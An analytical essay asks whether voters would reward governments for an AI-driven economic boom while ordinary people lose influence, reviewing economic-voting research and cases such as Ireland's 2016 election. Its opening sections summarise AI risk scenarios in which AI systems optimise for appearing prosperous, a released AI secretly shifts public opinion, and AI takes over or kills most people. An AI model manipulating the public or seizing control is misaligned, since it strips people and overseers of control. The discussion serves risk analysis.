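# Economic voting when AI raises growth and reduces human influence

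## The argument and its premises

Some researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) expect a period in which economies boom while people lose influence. As AI systems did more and more of the work, output and share prices would rise and many goods would become cheap, but companies, markets and governments would depend less and less on ordinary people. Countries that hold elections today would presumably continue to hold them. Voters tend to re-elect governments when the economy does well, which political scientists call economic voting, so they might reward the governments that presided over the boom and thereby approve the loss of their own influence.

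### How people could lose influence during a boom

Human influence here means people's power to shape what companies, markets and governments do. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) divides it into two forms. People exercise the first deliberately, by voting, striking, boycotting companies and choosing what to buy. The second is built in, because firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Both therefore have to serve people tolerably well even when nobody is pressing them to. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that the built-in form matters more, and that people overlook it because they have never seen a society without it.

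Their example is a cup of coffee. Customers can buy one, without anyone having voted for it, because farmers, shippers and baristas earn a living by supplying it and the customers earn money from their own work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything a country produces), and the share of GDP that pays for labour has stayed near 60% for over a century. States depend on people in a similar way. A government that wants tax revenue has reason to educate its people and keep them productive, and a government that sends soldiers against a crowd has to consider that they may refuse.

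If AI can do the work, that dependence shrinks. Firms that keep people in charge of decisions are outcompeted by firms that hand them to AI, and a state with automated police and weapons is less vulnerable to disobedience. People also lose some of their deliberate influence. A strike has little force against an employer who can run the business on AI, and a boycott matters less as households account for less of the spending. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of the dangers of AI, also links lost economic leverage to lost political influence. Voting is different because a person without a job still has a vote. The argument therefore focuses on elections, since the vote could outlast most of people's other means of influence.

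Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. Under relative disempowerment, people stay well off in absolute terms while their share of economic and political influence shrinks. They might live on income from shares, redistribution or a universal basic income (a regular state payment to everyone), even as the labour share, the part of national income that goes to people for their work, falls towards zero. Under absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy, for instance because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. The argument about voting fits only relative disempowerment, because people who cannot pay for heating have an ordinary economic grievance and would presumably vote on it.

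Kulveit and colleagues expect the relative case to come with strong growth, "potentially masking the underlying shift in economic power". They describe a similar pattern in the state, where crime and petty corruption might fall and public services might improve. Citizens would still vote and politicians would still take the formal decisions, but politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. Protest would lose force against a government that could foresee it. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes an imagined world around 2049 in which elections have similarly continued for some thirty years while losing their substance.

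The argument needs more than masking, though. A boom that hides a loss of influence keeps people from objecting to it. For voters to approve the loss through elections, they must also vote for the government because of the boom, and Kulveit and colleagues offer no evidence that they do.

### Prosperity as a target

Paul Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, describes a similar outcome but argues for it differently. Christiano works on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, and he worries that machine learning favours goals that are easy to measure over short periods. His first example is an election. Persuading Bob to vote for Alice is easy to measure, because one can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants is much harder, because trial and error can't answer that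 question. Christiano also contrasts a person's wealth on paper with their effective control over resources, which is very nearly the difference between prosperity and influence. He expects the gap in each contrast to widen as AI gets better at whatever people can measure.

Christiano's remark about prosperity comes from a passage on countries that try to stop. He writes that states that put on the brakes would fall behind economically and militarily, and that to "appear to be prosperous" is one of the easily measured goals the system is optimising for. He also says in the same passage that people really will be getting richer for a while, so he is not claiming that the prosperity is fake.

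In Christiano's account, many people would also have a vague sense that something had gone wrong. There might be large populist movements for reform, though he expects these to be badly aimed. The boom he describes supports the argument, but the public unease weakens it, because voters who are richer but uneasy could vote either way.

### How the public votes in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is a forecast written as a story, told mostly month by month, about a fictional American company called OpenBrain. One of its two endings includes a presidential election.

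AI is unpopular well before the story splits. In July 2027, 25% of Americans approve of OpenBrain and 60% disapprove. In August the White House offers job training and unemployment insurance and points to a historic stock market boom, but OpenBrain's net rating still falls towards −40%. By October, after a leaked memo about a dangerous AI system, a fifth of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem.

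In the first ending, OpenBrain continues the AI race. GDP grows enormously, and AI systems advise the government so well on job losses that workers are happy to be replaced. People later live on a luxurious basic income until the AI kills almost everyone in 2030. The main text covers 2028 without mentioning an election.

The second ending, in which the company slows down, covers the campaign at some length. In March 2028 voters mostly want AI to stop. The Vice President is trailing badly and runs on his administration's record of holding OpenBrain back from dangerous AI. His polls jump in July, when the United States and China agree a peace treaty. By September he leads by five points, which the text attributes to the administration releasing more information, a slower arms build-up and a lasting bargain with China. GDP growth turns "stratospheric" in the October entry, and he wins easily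 in November. Economic voting could have widened his margin, but he was already ahead before the boom appears. A superhuman AI released to the public in May, with secret instructions to improve public feeling about AI, may also have influenced the vote.

Voters in the election still approve a loss of influence. By then a committee of technology executives and government officials controls the most powerful AI. The Vice President's opponent wants Congress to control the AI instead, the Vice President replies that Congress would be too slow, and most of the public accepts this argument. *Introducing AI 2027*, the post that presented the scenario, says that even if AI stays obedient, power by default ends up with a few dozen "tech oligarchs" and members of the executive branch, and calls the result technofeudalism.

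None of this is evidence about real voters, because the writers decided how the public would vote. But it is telling that forecasters who imagined the period in such detail had their winning candidate recover through peace and openness rather than a rising stock market.

### Economic voting

Economic voting means voting for or against the government according to how the economy has done. The incumbent person or party tends to win more votes when the economy has done well than when it has done badly. Political scientists have found this pattern in democracies across the world, and some estimate its size with equations that relate votes to growth or income.

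Voters can apply the test to their own finances, which is called pocketbook voting, or to the national economy, which is called sociotropic voting. A nurse whose pay has not risen for three years while the news reports economic growth has a pocketbook reason to vote against the government and a sociotropic reason to vote for it. Research on American presidential elections finds that voters there lean towards the sociotropic test and mostly judge past performance, although expectations about the future matter more when the sitting president is not running.

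In an ordinary recovery, the sociotropic and pocketbook tests often give the same result, since growth brings jobs and better pay. But if AI made national output soar while pay stagnated, sociotropic voters might reward the government while pocketbook voters punished it. Economic voting is also weaker where voters find it hard to tell which party is responsible for the economy, and that could happen in a boom that private companies produce with a new technology.

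### The argument in four premises

The argument can now take a form in which each step stands on its own.

1. AI raises visible prosperity while human influence falls.
2. Voters credit the government for that prosperity and reward it.
3. The loss of influence costs the government fewer votes than the prosperity gains.
4. Expecting this, governments keep the policies behind the loss.

Conclusion: elections ratify the loss of influence.

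An election result ratifies a policy only if voters approve the policy, or if the result is taken as approval and this makes the policy harder to reverse. The second condition requires much less of voters, who may have had no view on AI policy, as long as the winners can claim a mandate and the losers believe them.

Premise 1 comes from Kulveit and colleagues and from Christiano, and premise 2 comes from research on elections. Premise 3 can hold even if voters mind the loss of human influence a good deal, provided they reward economic growth more. Premise 4 requires politicians to understand voters correctly and act on that understanding.

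### What would make each premise false

Premise 1 fails if the prosperity does not arrive, or arrives where few people can see it. This would happen under absolute disempowerment, or if wages fell early in the process before other income made up for the loss. The premise also fails if people keep their influence. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an overview of a handbook, summarises a chapter by Bertsou and colleagues on how AI can make public decisions harder to understand and question. It also describes a chapter by Yardımcı, who regards the dangers to democracy as serious but avoidable through regulation, fact checking, human oversight and better public knowledge of AI. If those remedies worked, voters could reward a boom without giving up their influence.

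It is hard to tell whether human influence has fallen. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the labour share, AI's own share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and the complexity of legislation. They admit that many of the systems these measures cover have no outside reference point. A falling labour share would fit their account, but it would also fit a country in which people work less, own more and govern themselves as well as before.

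Premise 1 could also fail because of timing. In the comments under his post, Christiano conceded that the phase in which people get richer and lose control "could be pretty brief" to an onlooker, and guessed that a takeover by robots might follow within about a year. The researcher Carl Shulman replied that such in-between states are unstable, because people with reasonably well-aligned AI would use it to undo the damage, and people who had lost the power to undo it would soon lose nearly everything. American presidential elections are four years apart, so a prosperous phase of one year could easily fall between two of them and end before it could affect a presidential vote.

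Premise 2 is false if voters credit the AI companies, or nobody, for the growth. It is also false if they judge the government by things the boom does not improve, such as rents or their own pay, or if they dislike AI so much that its economic benefits win the government no support. The last possibility has some basis in fact. Niquette and Cook (2025) mentioned both the boom and voters' worry in their December 2025 headline: *AI is powering Trump’s economy, but American voters are getting worried*.

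Refuting premise 3 would require showing that losing influence drives away at least as many votes as prosperity brings in. The premise could hold because voters don't notice the loss, or because they notice it and prefer the money. Surveys that ask people to choose between income and free elections can test only the second explanation, because respondents learn of the loss from the question. If voters re-elect the government without noticing the loss, they have not agreed to trade influence for prosperity, even if the winning party claims they have.

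Premise 4 fails if governments change course despite the electoral reward. In *AI 2027*, the slowdown comes in late 2027, a year before anyone votes, under immense public pressure and out of fear of the technology itself. Governments might also keep their policies for reasons unrelated to voters. The states Christiano describes, which slow down and fall behind, would face pressure from foreign rivals under any electoral system, and a state funded by AI profits would depend less on its citizens' taxes. The policies would then survive, as the argument predicts, but not because of economic voting.

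The argument also requires that elections can still change policy. Politicians have to fear losing office, and the winners have to be able to reverse the policies if they choose. On the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano compared AI systems to 100 billion employees to whom people have delegated their work, and said that people would eventually be unable to roll the change back. An election held after that point could not meaningfully ratify anything, because a vote the other way would have changed nothing. So the argument, if it works at all, works only early, while people have lost some of their influence but still have enough to take it back.

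## Which economic results voters respond to

The second premise is that voters credit and reward the government for the prosperity AI brings. But prosperity can mean rising output, rising pay, more jobs, stable prices or a strong stock market, and an AI boom could bring some of these without the others. Whether voters rewarded the government would then depend on which results they respond to. Researchers have been trying to work that out since the early 1970s.

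### How a vote equation works

Most of this work uses vote equations. For each past election, the researcher plots the incumbent party's share of the vote against an economic measure, such as growth before the election. The researcher then fits the straight line that minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line. The slope estimates how many extra percentage points of the vote go with each extra point of growth.

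Kulow (2024), in *Blog Post 2*, fitted such a line to the 18 US presidential elections from 1948 to 2016, using GDP growth in the second quarter of the election year:

incumbent party's share = 49.38 + 0.74 × growth

With growth of 3%, the line predicts 51.6% of the vote (49.38 + 2.22). Growth explains about a third of the variation between elections (an R² of 0.325, where 1 would mean every election lay exactly on the line). The 95% confidence interval for the slope runs from 0.17 to 1.30, so the true effect could be quite small or nearly double the estimate.

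A researcher can add more variables, so that each coefficient measures the effect of one variable while the others stay the same. This works badly when two variables nearly always move together. Burdekin (1985), in *Fluctuations in U.S. Voting Behavior*, notes that the correlation between annual changes in US output and in unemployment was close to −0.9 from 1948 to 1971. If unemployment falls whenever output rises, it is hard to tell from election results which of the two voters reward. Output and household income pose the same problem, and an AI boom could easily make them diverge.

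### Output, income and unemployment

Kramer (1971) made the first major attempt to measure the economy's effect on voting, in *Short-Term Fluctuations in U.S. Voting Behavior, 1896–1964*, which studied votes for the House of Representatives. His models accounted for close to two-thirds of the variation in the vote, and the main economic variable was the change in real income per head. Unemployment and inflation had little effect of their own, although Burdekin notes that inflation did have an effect once Kramer had corrected an error in his data. Kiewiet and Udell later re-estimated the model with better historical figures in *Twenty-five Years after Kramer*, and found that the effect of income was much the same whichever series they used.

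The economist George Stigler objected in 1973 that results like Kramer's depended on how the researcher defined the variables and which years were included. He thought voters disregarded average income when they chose between parties. Burdekin tested the objection on the 18 presidential elections from 1916 to 1984, trying each economic variable separately alongside a term for whether the sitting president was standing again. Election-year growth in real gross national product (GNP, a close relative of GDP) explained 62% of the variation, the election-year change in unemployment 58%, and inflation no more than 17%. But inflation did matter when combined with growth, and the two together explained 73%. In that combination, each point of growth was associated with a gain of about 1.1 points of the vote, and each point of inflation over the previous two years with a loss of about half a point.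 Burdekin also left out three neighbouring elections at a time to check whether any stretch of years behaved differently, and found no significant difference.

This answers Stigler's doubt about whether the economy matters to voters at all, but it doesn't show which part of the economy matters. Growth and unemployment fit the results almost equally well, and they moved together throughout the period, which they might not do in an AI boom. In Burdekin's unemployment equation, each extra point of unemployment reduced the incumbent party's vote by 1.9 points. If AI raised output and raised unemployment by three points, his growth equation would predict a gain for the government, while his unemployment equation would predict a loss of nearly six points.

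### An equation for output and an equation for income

Ray Fair, an economist at Yale, published his first presidential vote equation in 1978 and has revised it ever since. Fair (2009), in *Presidential and Congressional Vote‐Share Equations*, used elections from 1916 to 2006 and found strong evidence that the economy affects votes for president and for the House in similar ways. PollyVote's *Fair’s presidential vote equation* gives a recent version:

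V = 48.06 + I × (0.21 + 0.673 G − 0.721 P + 0.792 Z) + 2.25 DPER − 3.76 DUR + 3.25 WAR

V is the Democratic share of the two-party vote. G, P and Z describe the economy. G is the annualized growth rate of real GDP per head in the first three quarters of the election year. P is the inflation rate over the 15 quarters before the election, and Z is the number of those quarters in which GDP per head grew faster than 3.2% a year. I is 1 under a Democratic president and −1 under a Republican, so growth helps whichever party holds the White House. DPER accounts for the advantage of a president who runs again, and DUR for the votes lost by a party that has been in office for two terms or more. WAR applies only to a few elections around the world wars.

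The coefficients have been fairly stable. In the 2016 version that Conversable Economist (2016) describes, a point of growth added 0.667 points to the vote share and a point of inflation subtracted 0.690, almost the same as in the later version, though the effect of a strong quarter has fallen from 0.968 to 0.792 points. In Fair's early tests, growth in the election year was the most important economic variable, which Fair took to mean that voters look back only about a year.

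Douglas Hibbs's "Bread and Peace" model uses household income instead of output. Its only two variables are the growth of real disposable income per head (household income after taxes and transfers, corrected for inflation) over the whole presidential term, with more weight on recent quarters, and the number of American military deaths in Korea and Vietnam. Hibbs tried 22 variations that drew on other researchers' work, and none improved the model. Income growth is also standard in forecasts for Congress, and smotus uses it for the 2026 midterms in *GOP on track for a thumpin*.

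Gelman, Hill and Vehtari (2020) present a simpler version in their statistics textbook *Regression and Other Stories*. They leave out the war deaths and fit a line to the 16 presidential elections from 1952 to 2012:

incumbent party's share = 46.3 + 3.0 × income growth

According to this line, a government whose voters' incomes have not grown gets 46.3% of the vote and loses. It needs income growth of a little over 1.2% a year to reach half the vote. The slope isn't directly comparable with Fair's 0.673, though it is much larger. Growth averaged over four years varies much less than growth over three quarters, so each percentage point corresponds to a larger difference in vote share.

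### Few elections and many voters

These equations use a few dozen elections at most, so one unusual election can change them a great deal. When Kulow included 2020, the slope of the line fell from 0.74 to 0.27. Output had collapsed that spring as the pandemic closed businesses, while emergency government payments had raised household income. No other recent American election had seen output and income move so sharply in opposite directions, and Mellon's *Sensitivity of Presidential Elections to Aggregate Economic Activity* shows that predictions for 2020 differed starkly from one common economic variable to another. Donald Trump lost with nearly 48% of the two-party vote, which was far better than one would expect of a president in a historic slump, but worse than one would expect of a president whose voters had just received large cheques.

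With so few elections, an equation can also easily fit past results by luck. Economist Writing Every Day's *A Simple Presidential Election Model, Using Three Economic Variables* raises this problem and notes that Fair's equation overestimated Trump's share in 2020 by 3.4 points. It also quotes election modellers who found that economic conditions mattered only when the president was standing again, and that the effect had shrunk because a polarised electorate contains fewer swing voters. If they are right, equations based on elections since 1916 overstate how much a boom helps presidents today. Western Europe seems to be different. *A Changing Economic Vote in Western Europe?* found that economic voting there had been stable over time.

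There are few elections to study, but a single survey covers many voters. Duch and Stevenson (2005) combined 163 national surveys from 18 countries, conducted between 1979 and 2001, in *Context and the Economic Vote*. Respondents said how they had voted or would vote, and whether the national economy had got better, stayed the same or got worse. For each survey, Duch and Stevenson estimated how the vote for the chief executive's party would change if everyone's view of the economy worsened by one step. They controlled for party loyalty, political opinions and characteristics such as age, religion and class.

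On average the party lost about five points. The estimates for single surveys ranged from a loss of 15 points to a gain of 8, and about 80% of them were losses. The effect was strong in Britain, Ireland, Spain, New Zealand and US presidential elections, and close to zero in Italy, Belgium and elections to the US Congress. The result for Congress appears to conflict with Kramer and Fair, who both find an effect on House votes. The effect also changed over time within countries. In Britain it was several times larger in the 1980s than in the 1990s.

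The survey results support premise 2 in one respect. Duch and Stevenson calculated that a government gains as much when everyone's view of the economy improves by one step as it loses when everyone's view worsens by one step. This suggests that a boom can help a government, although some researchers have suspected that voters punish bad times more than they reward good ones. But the surveys measure people's opinions of the economy, so they don't show that a government would benefit from GDP growth that leaves those opinions unchanged. People who already support the government may also be more likely to say that the economy is doing well, and controlling for party loyalty removes only part of that problem.

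### A boom in output without a boom in income

Suppose a Democratic president seeks a second term during an AI boom that began in January of the election year. GDP per head is growing at 8% that year, and there have been three quarters of strong growth. Over the whole term, real disposable income per head has grown by 1% a year and inflation has averaged 2%. Fair's equation gives the following result.

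| Part of the equation | Calculation | Points of the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, Democratic president, standing again | 48.06 + 0.21 + 2.25 | 50.52 |
| Growth | 0.673 × 8 | +5.38 |
| Inflation | −0.721 × 2 | −1.44 |
| Strong quarters | 0.792 × 3 | +2.38 |
| Predicted share | | 56.84 |

A share of 56.8% would be a landslide. (A Republican president in the same position would get 60.7%, because the equation includes a small Republican advantage.) The income line gives 46.3 + 3.0 × 1, or 49.3%, a narrow defeat. The two measures of the economy give predictions seven and a half points apart for the same boom.

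Neither figure is precise. Fair puts the standard error of his equation at about 3 points, and elections typically fall nearly 4 points from the income line, so a president with a prediction of 49.3% could well win. The GDP-based prediction is also less reliable because the boom lies at or beyond the edge of the data. In the figures Burdekin used, election-year growth never exceeded 6.8% between 1948 and 1984. Growth reached 13.7% in 1936, which Fair's data include, but the country was then recovering from the Depression and people were going back to work. If the AI boom lasted the whole term, all 15 quarters would count as strong and the equation would give the president 66.3% of the two-party vote, more than any presidential candidate has won since at least 1916.

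The gap between output and income poses a harder problem than the growth rate. In most years the two grow at rates within a point or two of each other. In 2023, US GDP per head rose by 2.3% and real disposable income per head by 1.1%, according to *How would the election turn out if Biden or Trump were replaced*. Fair's coefficient therefore measures how much growth helped presidents when a good part of it reached households. If voters were rewarding income, and output only rose alongside it, the coefficient would be useless for predicting votes in a boom where the two stopped rising together. Income per head is also an average, so large gains at the top can raise it even if most people gain nothing.

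The two equations also have no term for how people feel about AI. Some forecasters account for public feeling by including the president's popularity. *The Political Economy Model Presidential Forecast for 2024* (2024), for instance, predicts the vote from popularity and economic growth. If voters blamed the president for a technology they disliked, his popularity would presumably suffer, and this kind of forecast would fall even if GDP grew rapidly.

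### Ireland in February 2016

Ireland has held an election under conditions quite close to the worked example. Its economy collapsed after 2008, and in 2010 the government had to accept a rescue loan from the European Union and the International Monetary Fund. Voters removed that government in 2011. Fine Gael, a centre-right party, and Labour formed a coalition with 113 of the 166 seats in the Dáil, the lower house of parliament. The coalition cut spending and raised taxes, and Ireland left the rescue programme at the end of 2013.

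By the next election, on 26 February 2016, the economic figures looked excellent. Official statistics showed growth of around 7% in 2015, the fastest in the European Union, and unemployment had fallen from about 15% in 2012 to about 9%. Fine Gael campaigned on the recovery with the slogan "Let's keep the recovery going", and the prime minister, Enda Kenny, warned that other parties would put it at risk.

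Fine Gael's share of first-preference votes fell from 36.1% to 25.5%, and Labour's from 19.4% to 6.6%. Together they fell from 113 seats to 57, in a Dáil that now had 158. Kenny returned as prime minister only after ten weeks of negotiation, leading a minority government without Labour, so Fine Gael hardly stayed in office because voters had rewarded it.

In March 2016 Ireland's Central Statistics Office put growth in 2015 at 7.8%. In July it revised the figure to about 26%, which prompted the American economist Paul Krugman to coin the phrase "leprechaun economics". People in Ireland had not noticed growth on that scale. The figure was so high because multinational companies had moved assets, above all intellectual property such as patents, to their Irish subsidiaries during 2015, and aircraft-leasing firms had moved planes onto Irish books.

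Transferring a patent isn't production, so it doesn't add to GDP, but the income the patent earns afterwards does. Once an Irish subsidiary owned the rights to a product, it could pay a factory in Asia to make it and sell it to customers in Europe, and statisticians recorded the profit as value produced in Ireland. Hardly any of it reached Irish households, because the work took place elsewhere and the profits belonged to foreign shareholders. The Irish state did benefit, since its corporation tax revenue rose by about half in 2015, but the increase was small compared with the sums involved. The Central Statistics Office later introduced a modified measure of national income that removes most of these effects. For 2016 it was roughly a third smaller than GDP.

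Voters in February could have responded to the 7% that the government kept mentioning, though not to the figure that appeared in July, and Ireland was one of the countries where Duch and Stevenson had found strong economic voting. The election is therefore decent evidence against the idea that voters reward GDP as such. It is weaker evidence that they reward income, because voters had many other reasons to oppose the coalition. They were angry about new water charges, rising rents, crowded hospitals and years of cuts. Labour had broken promises from 2011, and both governing parties were falling from an unusually good result. Household finances were also improving by 2016, if much more slowly than GDP, so a simple income equation wouldn't have predicted that the governing parties would lose 23 points of the vote either.

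An AI boom could look similar in the national accounts. A trained AI system is intellectual property, and a company can hold it in one country, run it in a second and sell its services in a third. GDP would rise sharply in the country where the company booked its profits.

### Share prices

*Social Mood, Stock Market Performance, and U.S. Presidential Elections* (Prechter et al., 2012) found that US presidents seeking re-election won by larger margins when share prices had risen beforehand. GDP growth also predicted the result when used alone, but it no longer made a significant difference once the analysis included share prices. Inflation and unemployment made no significant difference.

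Prechter and colleagues think the stock market reflects the public's general mood, and that voters in a good mood favor whoever is in office, rather than rewarding presidents for making them richer. Share prices could also predict votes without influencing them, because investors try to foresee both the economy and the election. The relationship is also far from reliable. The S&P 500 index of large American companies rose by nearly half between Trump's inauguration in January 2017 and the election of November 2020, but he lost. It rose by about a fifth between January 2024 and the election that November, and the Democrats lost. The 2024 result doesn't contradict Prechter and colleagues, because they found no such effect for a president's party when the president isn't running, as Joe Biden wasn't.

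An AI boom gives a more specific reason to doubt the stock market as a guide to votes. Shares rise when investors expect higher profits, and AI can raise profits by letting companies employ fewer people. In past booms, a rising market usually meant that employers were hiring. If it came to mean that they were about to stop, the old correlation between share prices and votes would be a poor basis for predicting votes, and a rising market could put voters in a worse mood.

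### Inflation and the defeats of 2024

In 2024 the American economy was growing, unemployment was low and share prices were at record highs, but the Democrats lost the presidency. Fair's final prediction gave them 49.5% of the two-party vote, very close to the actual 49.3%. In his equation, growth helped the Democrats and inflation hurt them, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. He concludes that they would probably have won if inflation had been much lower. Based on his coefficient, inflation two and a half points lower over the term would have added 1.8 points to their share, raising the prediction to 51.3%.

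Annual inflation peaked at 9% in June 2022 and was far lower by the time people voted, but this meant only that prices were rising more slowly. According to Inquirer's *Trump voters said they were angry about the economy*, the real income of the typical household fell from $81,210 in 2019 to $77,540 in 2022 because pay failed to keep up with prices. By 2023 it had recovered to $80,610, still slightly below its 2019 level. The share of Americans who described their own finances as excellent or good fell from 50% in 2019 to 41% in 2024. So some of the apparent dislike of inflation may be ordinary pocketbook voting by people who had become poorer.

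In the 1990s the economist Robert Shiller asked Americans what bothered them most about inflation, and the most common answer by far was that it made them poorer. Few economists gave that answer, since in theory wages rise along with prices and most people end up about where they started. *Why Do We Dislike Inflation?* (Stantcheva, 2024) found a reason for the disagreement. People who get a pay rise during inflation tend to attribute it to their own performance at work, not to higher prices. A worker whose pay and cost of living both go up by 6% therefore feels that she earned the pay rise and that somebody imposed the higher prices on her. As a result, voters blame the government for the higher prices but don't credit it for the higher pay.

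In 2024, every governing party that faced a national election in a developed country lost vote share, for the first time in almost 120 years of records, according to the *Financial Times*. In Britain the Conservatives fell from 44% to 24% of the vote and lost office. Japan's governing coalition lost its majority. These countries had different parties, policies and growth rates, but all had been through a surge in prices. They had also all been through a pandemic, and many had angry arguments about immigration, so inflation may not explain all of the losses. Mexico, which is outside that group, also had high inflation, but its government had roughly doubled the minimum wage in real terms since 2018, and the governing party's candidate won the presidency in a landslide.

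### When only some goods become cheaper

AI might lower prices, which is one of the main ways ordinary people could gain from it. If legal advice, software, tutoring and entertainment became very cheap, the same pay would buy more. Real disposable income would rise, because statisticians adjust it for prices, and an income-based equation would predict as much extra support for the government as it would from an equivalent pay rise.

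But people buy different things, and AI won't make all of them cheaper. It can't produce more land where people want to live, and data centres compete with households for electricity. Suppose rent, food and energy prices rise by 6% a year while everything else becomes 6% cheaper. For a household that spends half its budget on each group, the cost of living doesn't change. A poorer household that spends three-quarters of its budget on rent, food and energy faces inflation of 3% (0.75 × 6 − 0.25 × 6). If its pay goes up by 1%, it is about 2% worse off each year, even though the official index, which averages over all households, may show no inflation.

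Even a household that came out ahead might not feel better off. In *Exposure to Grocery Prices and Inflation Expectations*, D'Acunto, Malmendier and colleagues (2021) matched American households' shopping records with their expectations of inflation. The prices of frequently bought goods influenced those expectations most, and price increases had more influence than cuts of the same size. Someone who goes to the supermarket twice a week notices changes in the price of eggs and coffee. The same person might need a lawyer once in ten years, and would have to remember what the last one charged to appreciate the saving. A service that becomes free no longer has a price to notice. Both findings suggest that cheap AI services would help a government's popularity less than expensive food would hurt it.

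None of the vote equations can test this directly, because they treat inflation as a single number. Fair's equation is especially unsuited because it uses the size of the price change and ignores its direction, so the government loses as many votes when prices fall by 2% a year as when they rise by 2%. That is a reasonable choice for data that include 1932, when prices fell because the economy had collapsed and voters removed Herbert Hoover. Voters would welcome falling prices much more if the cause were AI making things cheaper to produce, but American elections since 1916 provide little evidence of how many votes this would win.

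## Who gains from the growth

Most of the income from an AI boom could go to shareholders and a few highly paid workers. If voters reward a government only for growth that raises their own incomes, premise 2 would fail in such a boom. But some studies find that voters also reward governments when richer people's incomes rise, and that poor voters do this as readily as anyone else.

### Votes and the incomes of the rich

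In *Partisan Biases in Economic Accountability*, Bartels (2007) used surveys of 15,976 American voters across the 14 presidential elections from 1952 to 2004. He estimated each voter's probability of voting for the president's party from income growth in the election year, the number of years the party had held the White House and the voter's party loyalty.

Bartels began with growth in average disposable income. Each extra point of growth made an otherwise undecided voter about three percentage points more likely to support the president's party, but voters in the bottom third of the income range barely responded. Average income might be a bad guide to how poor families are doing, so Bartels added the income growth of families at the 20th percentile, who are better off than a fifth of all families. Low-income voters responded a little to that, and more to the income growth of families with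 higher incomes. The table converts his estimates to show how many percentage points more likely an otherwise undecided low-income voter became to support the president's party when income at each level grew by one point.

| Families whose income grew | Rise in support among low-income voters (points) |
|---|---|
| 20th percentile | 1.4 |
| 40th percentile | 2.9 |
| 60th percentile | 2.4 |
| 80th percentile | 2.6 |
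| 95th percentile | 3.9 |

Middle- and high-income voters also responded strongly to income growth at the 95th percentile. Across the whole electorate, one percentage point of growth at that level brought the president's party as much extra support as four points of growth in average income.

Bartels tested whether people's beliefs about the economy could explain the votes. Surveys since 1980 show that people of all incomes thought better of the national economy when incomes near the top had grown. But this effect was only half as large as that of average income, far too small to explain the votes. He also considered campaign money, since rich families might give more to the president's party after a good year. But campaign spending had no visible effect on low-income voters, who responded to top incomes at least as strongly as everyone else did.

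The result could also be a fluke, as Bartels concedes, because the 16,000 voters come from only 14 election years. The effect hardly changed when he left out each election in turn, and he found it under presidents of both parties. Still, some implications of his estimates are hard to believe. In 2004, incomes at the 95th percentile fell by 0.6% while average income rose by 2.4%. According to Bartels, George W. Bush would have won by 13 points instead of 2 if incomes near the top had kept pace with the average, yet most voters can't have known that those incomes had fallen behind.

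*Economic Voting and Economic Inequality* (2017) compares models of the presidential elections from 1952 to 2012. Models that use the incomes of separate fifths of the population fit the results no better or worse than models that use total income. The two kinds of model can predict different results when growth is very uneven, but past elections don't show which to trust. The same problem arises with output and income, which have usually moved together.

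The evidence from other countries is somewhat stronger. In *Inequality and Electoral Accountability* (2016), Timothy Hicks, Alan Jacobs and Scott Matthews examined surveys and election results from 15 rich democracies. They found no sign that poor and middle-income voters punished governments when inequality rose, and a good deal of evidence that electorates rewarded growth that went mainly to the rich. But the reward shrank as the rich's share of income grew. An AI boom that moved most national income from workers to owners would raise that share far beyond anything in their data, so voters might stop tolerating such unequal growth.

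The highest incomes Bartels had figures for were those of families at the 95th percentile, who might be two well-paid professionals with a mortgage. His figures can't show how voters would respond if the gains went to a few thousand large shareholders. An AI boom could also reduce the incomes of lawyers and programmers near the 95th percentile while making the owners of AI companies much richer. Going by Bartels's figures, the government would then lose votes.

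### Good news for whom

Voters might reward a government for growth they don't gain from because they read that the economy is doing well. Jacobs, Matthews and colleagues (2021), in *Whose News?*, tested part of this explanation on 32 large American newspapers over about 40 years. They collected nearly 2.5 million articles that mentioned the economy, left out the business pages and used software to pick out those mainly about the US economy. They scored each article by subtracting the number of negative words from the number of positive words and dividing by the total number of words. A 500-word article with 20 positive words and 10 negative ones would score 0.02.

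The news became more positive when the incomes of the richest fifth grew. A fairly large rise in those incomes (one standard deviation, with growth in the other groups held constant) was associated with an improvement in tone of 0.14 to 0.21 standard deviations. That is a third to a half the size of the worsening associated with a recession (0.43 standard deviations). Growth in the incomes of the poorest 40% had no detectable connection with tone.

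Jacobs and colleagues think the tone of the news follows the income share of the richest 1% because of what journalists cover, not because they favor the rich. The pattern was the same in newspapers that leaned Democratic and those that leaned Republican. Journalists mostly report on output, jobs and share prices, and since the 1980s these have risen and fallen with top incomes much more than with ordinary ones. Between 1993 and 2000, the incomes of the richest 1% nearly doubled, while everyone else's grew by a fifth. When they took GDP growth, unemployment and share prices into account, more than 60% of the link between the tone of the news and the top 1%'s income share disappeared. Human readers also read 2,000 of the articles and found that hardly any mentioned inequality.

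An AI boom would probably produce a lot of good economic news of this kind. Output and share prices would rise, and journalists would presumably keep treating these gains as signs of a healthy economy. But the tone of the news gets worse when unemployment rises, and GDP growth had much less effect on tone once the analysis included unemployment. The explanation therefore works better for a boom in which people keep their jobs on flat pay than for one in which they lose them.

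Jacobs and colleagues measured the tone of newspapers, not votes, and fewer people now read newspapers. It is also uncertain how much voters care about the figures journalists like to report. *Processing macroeconomic signals* (2025) finds that inflation consistently affects how people judge the economy, while the effects of growth and share prices are more mixed.

### People who lose work to machines

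People who lose their jobs know it whether or not they follow the news. Schaffner and Soler find that some Americans still vote according to their personal finances, despite strong party loyalties. Studies of industrial robots give some idea of how people who lose their jobs might vote during an AI boom.

*Political Machinery* (2018), by Carl Benedikt Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen, compared local labour markets across the United States. It found that Donald Trump did better in 2016 in places where employers had brought in more robots, even after accounting for import competition and offshoring. It estimated that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and therefore the presidency, if exposure to robots had not increased in the years just before the election. Trump won each of these states by less than one percentage point, so even a small effect would have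 been enough. Because the Democrats held the White House, a vote for Trump could have been a vote against the incumbent party or for what he promised.

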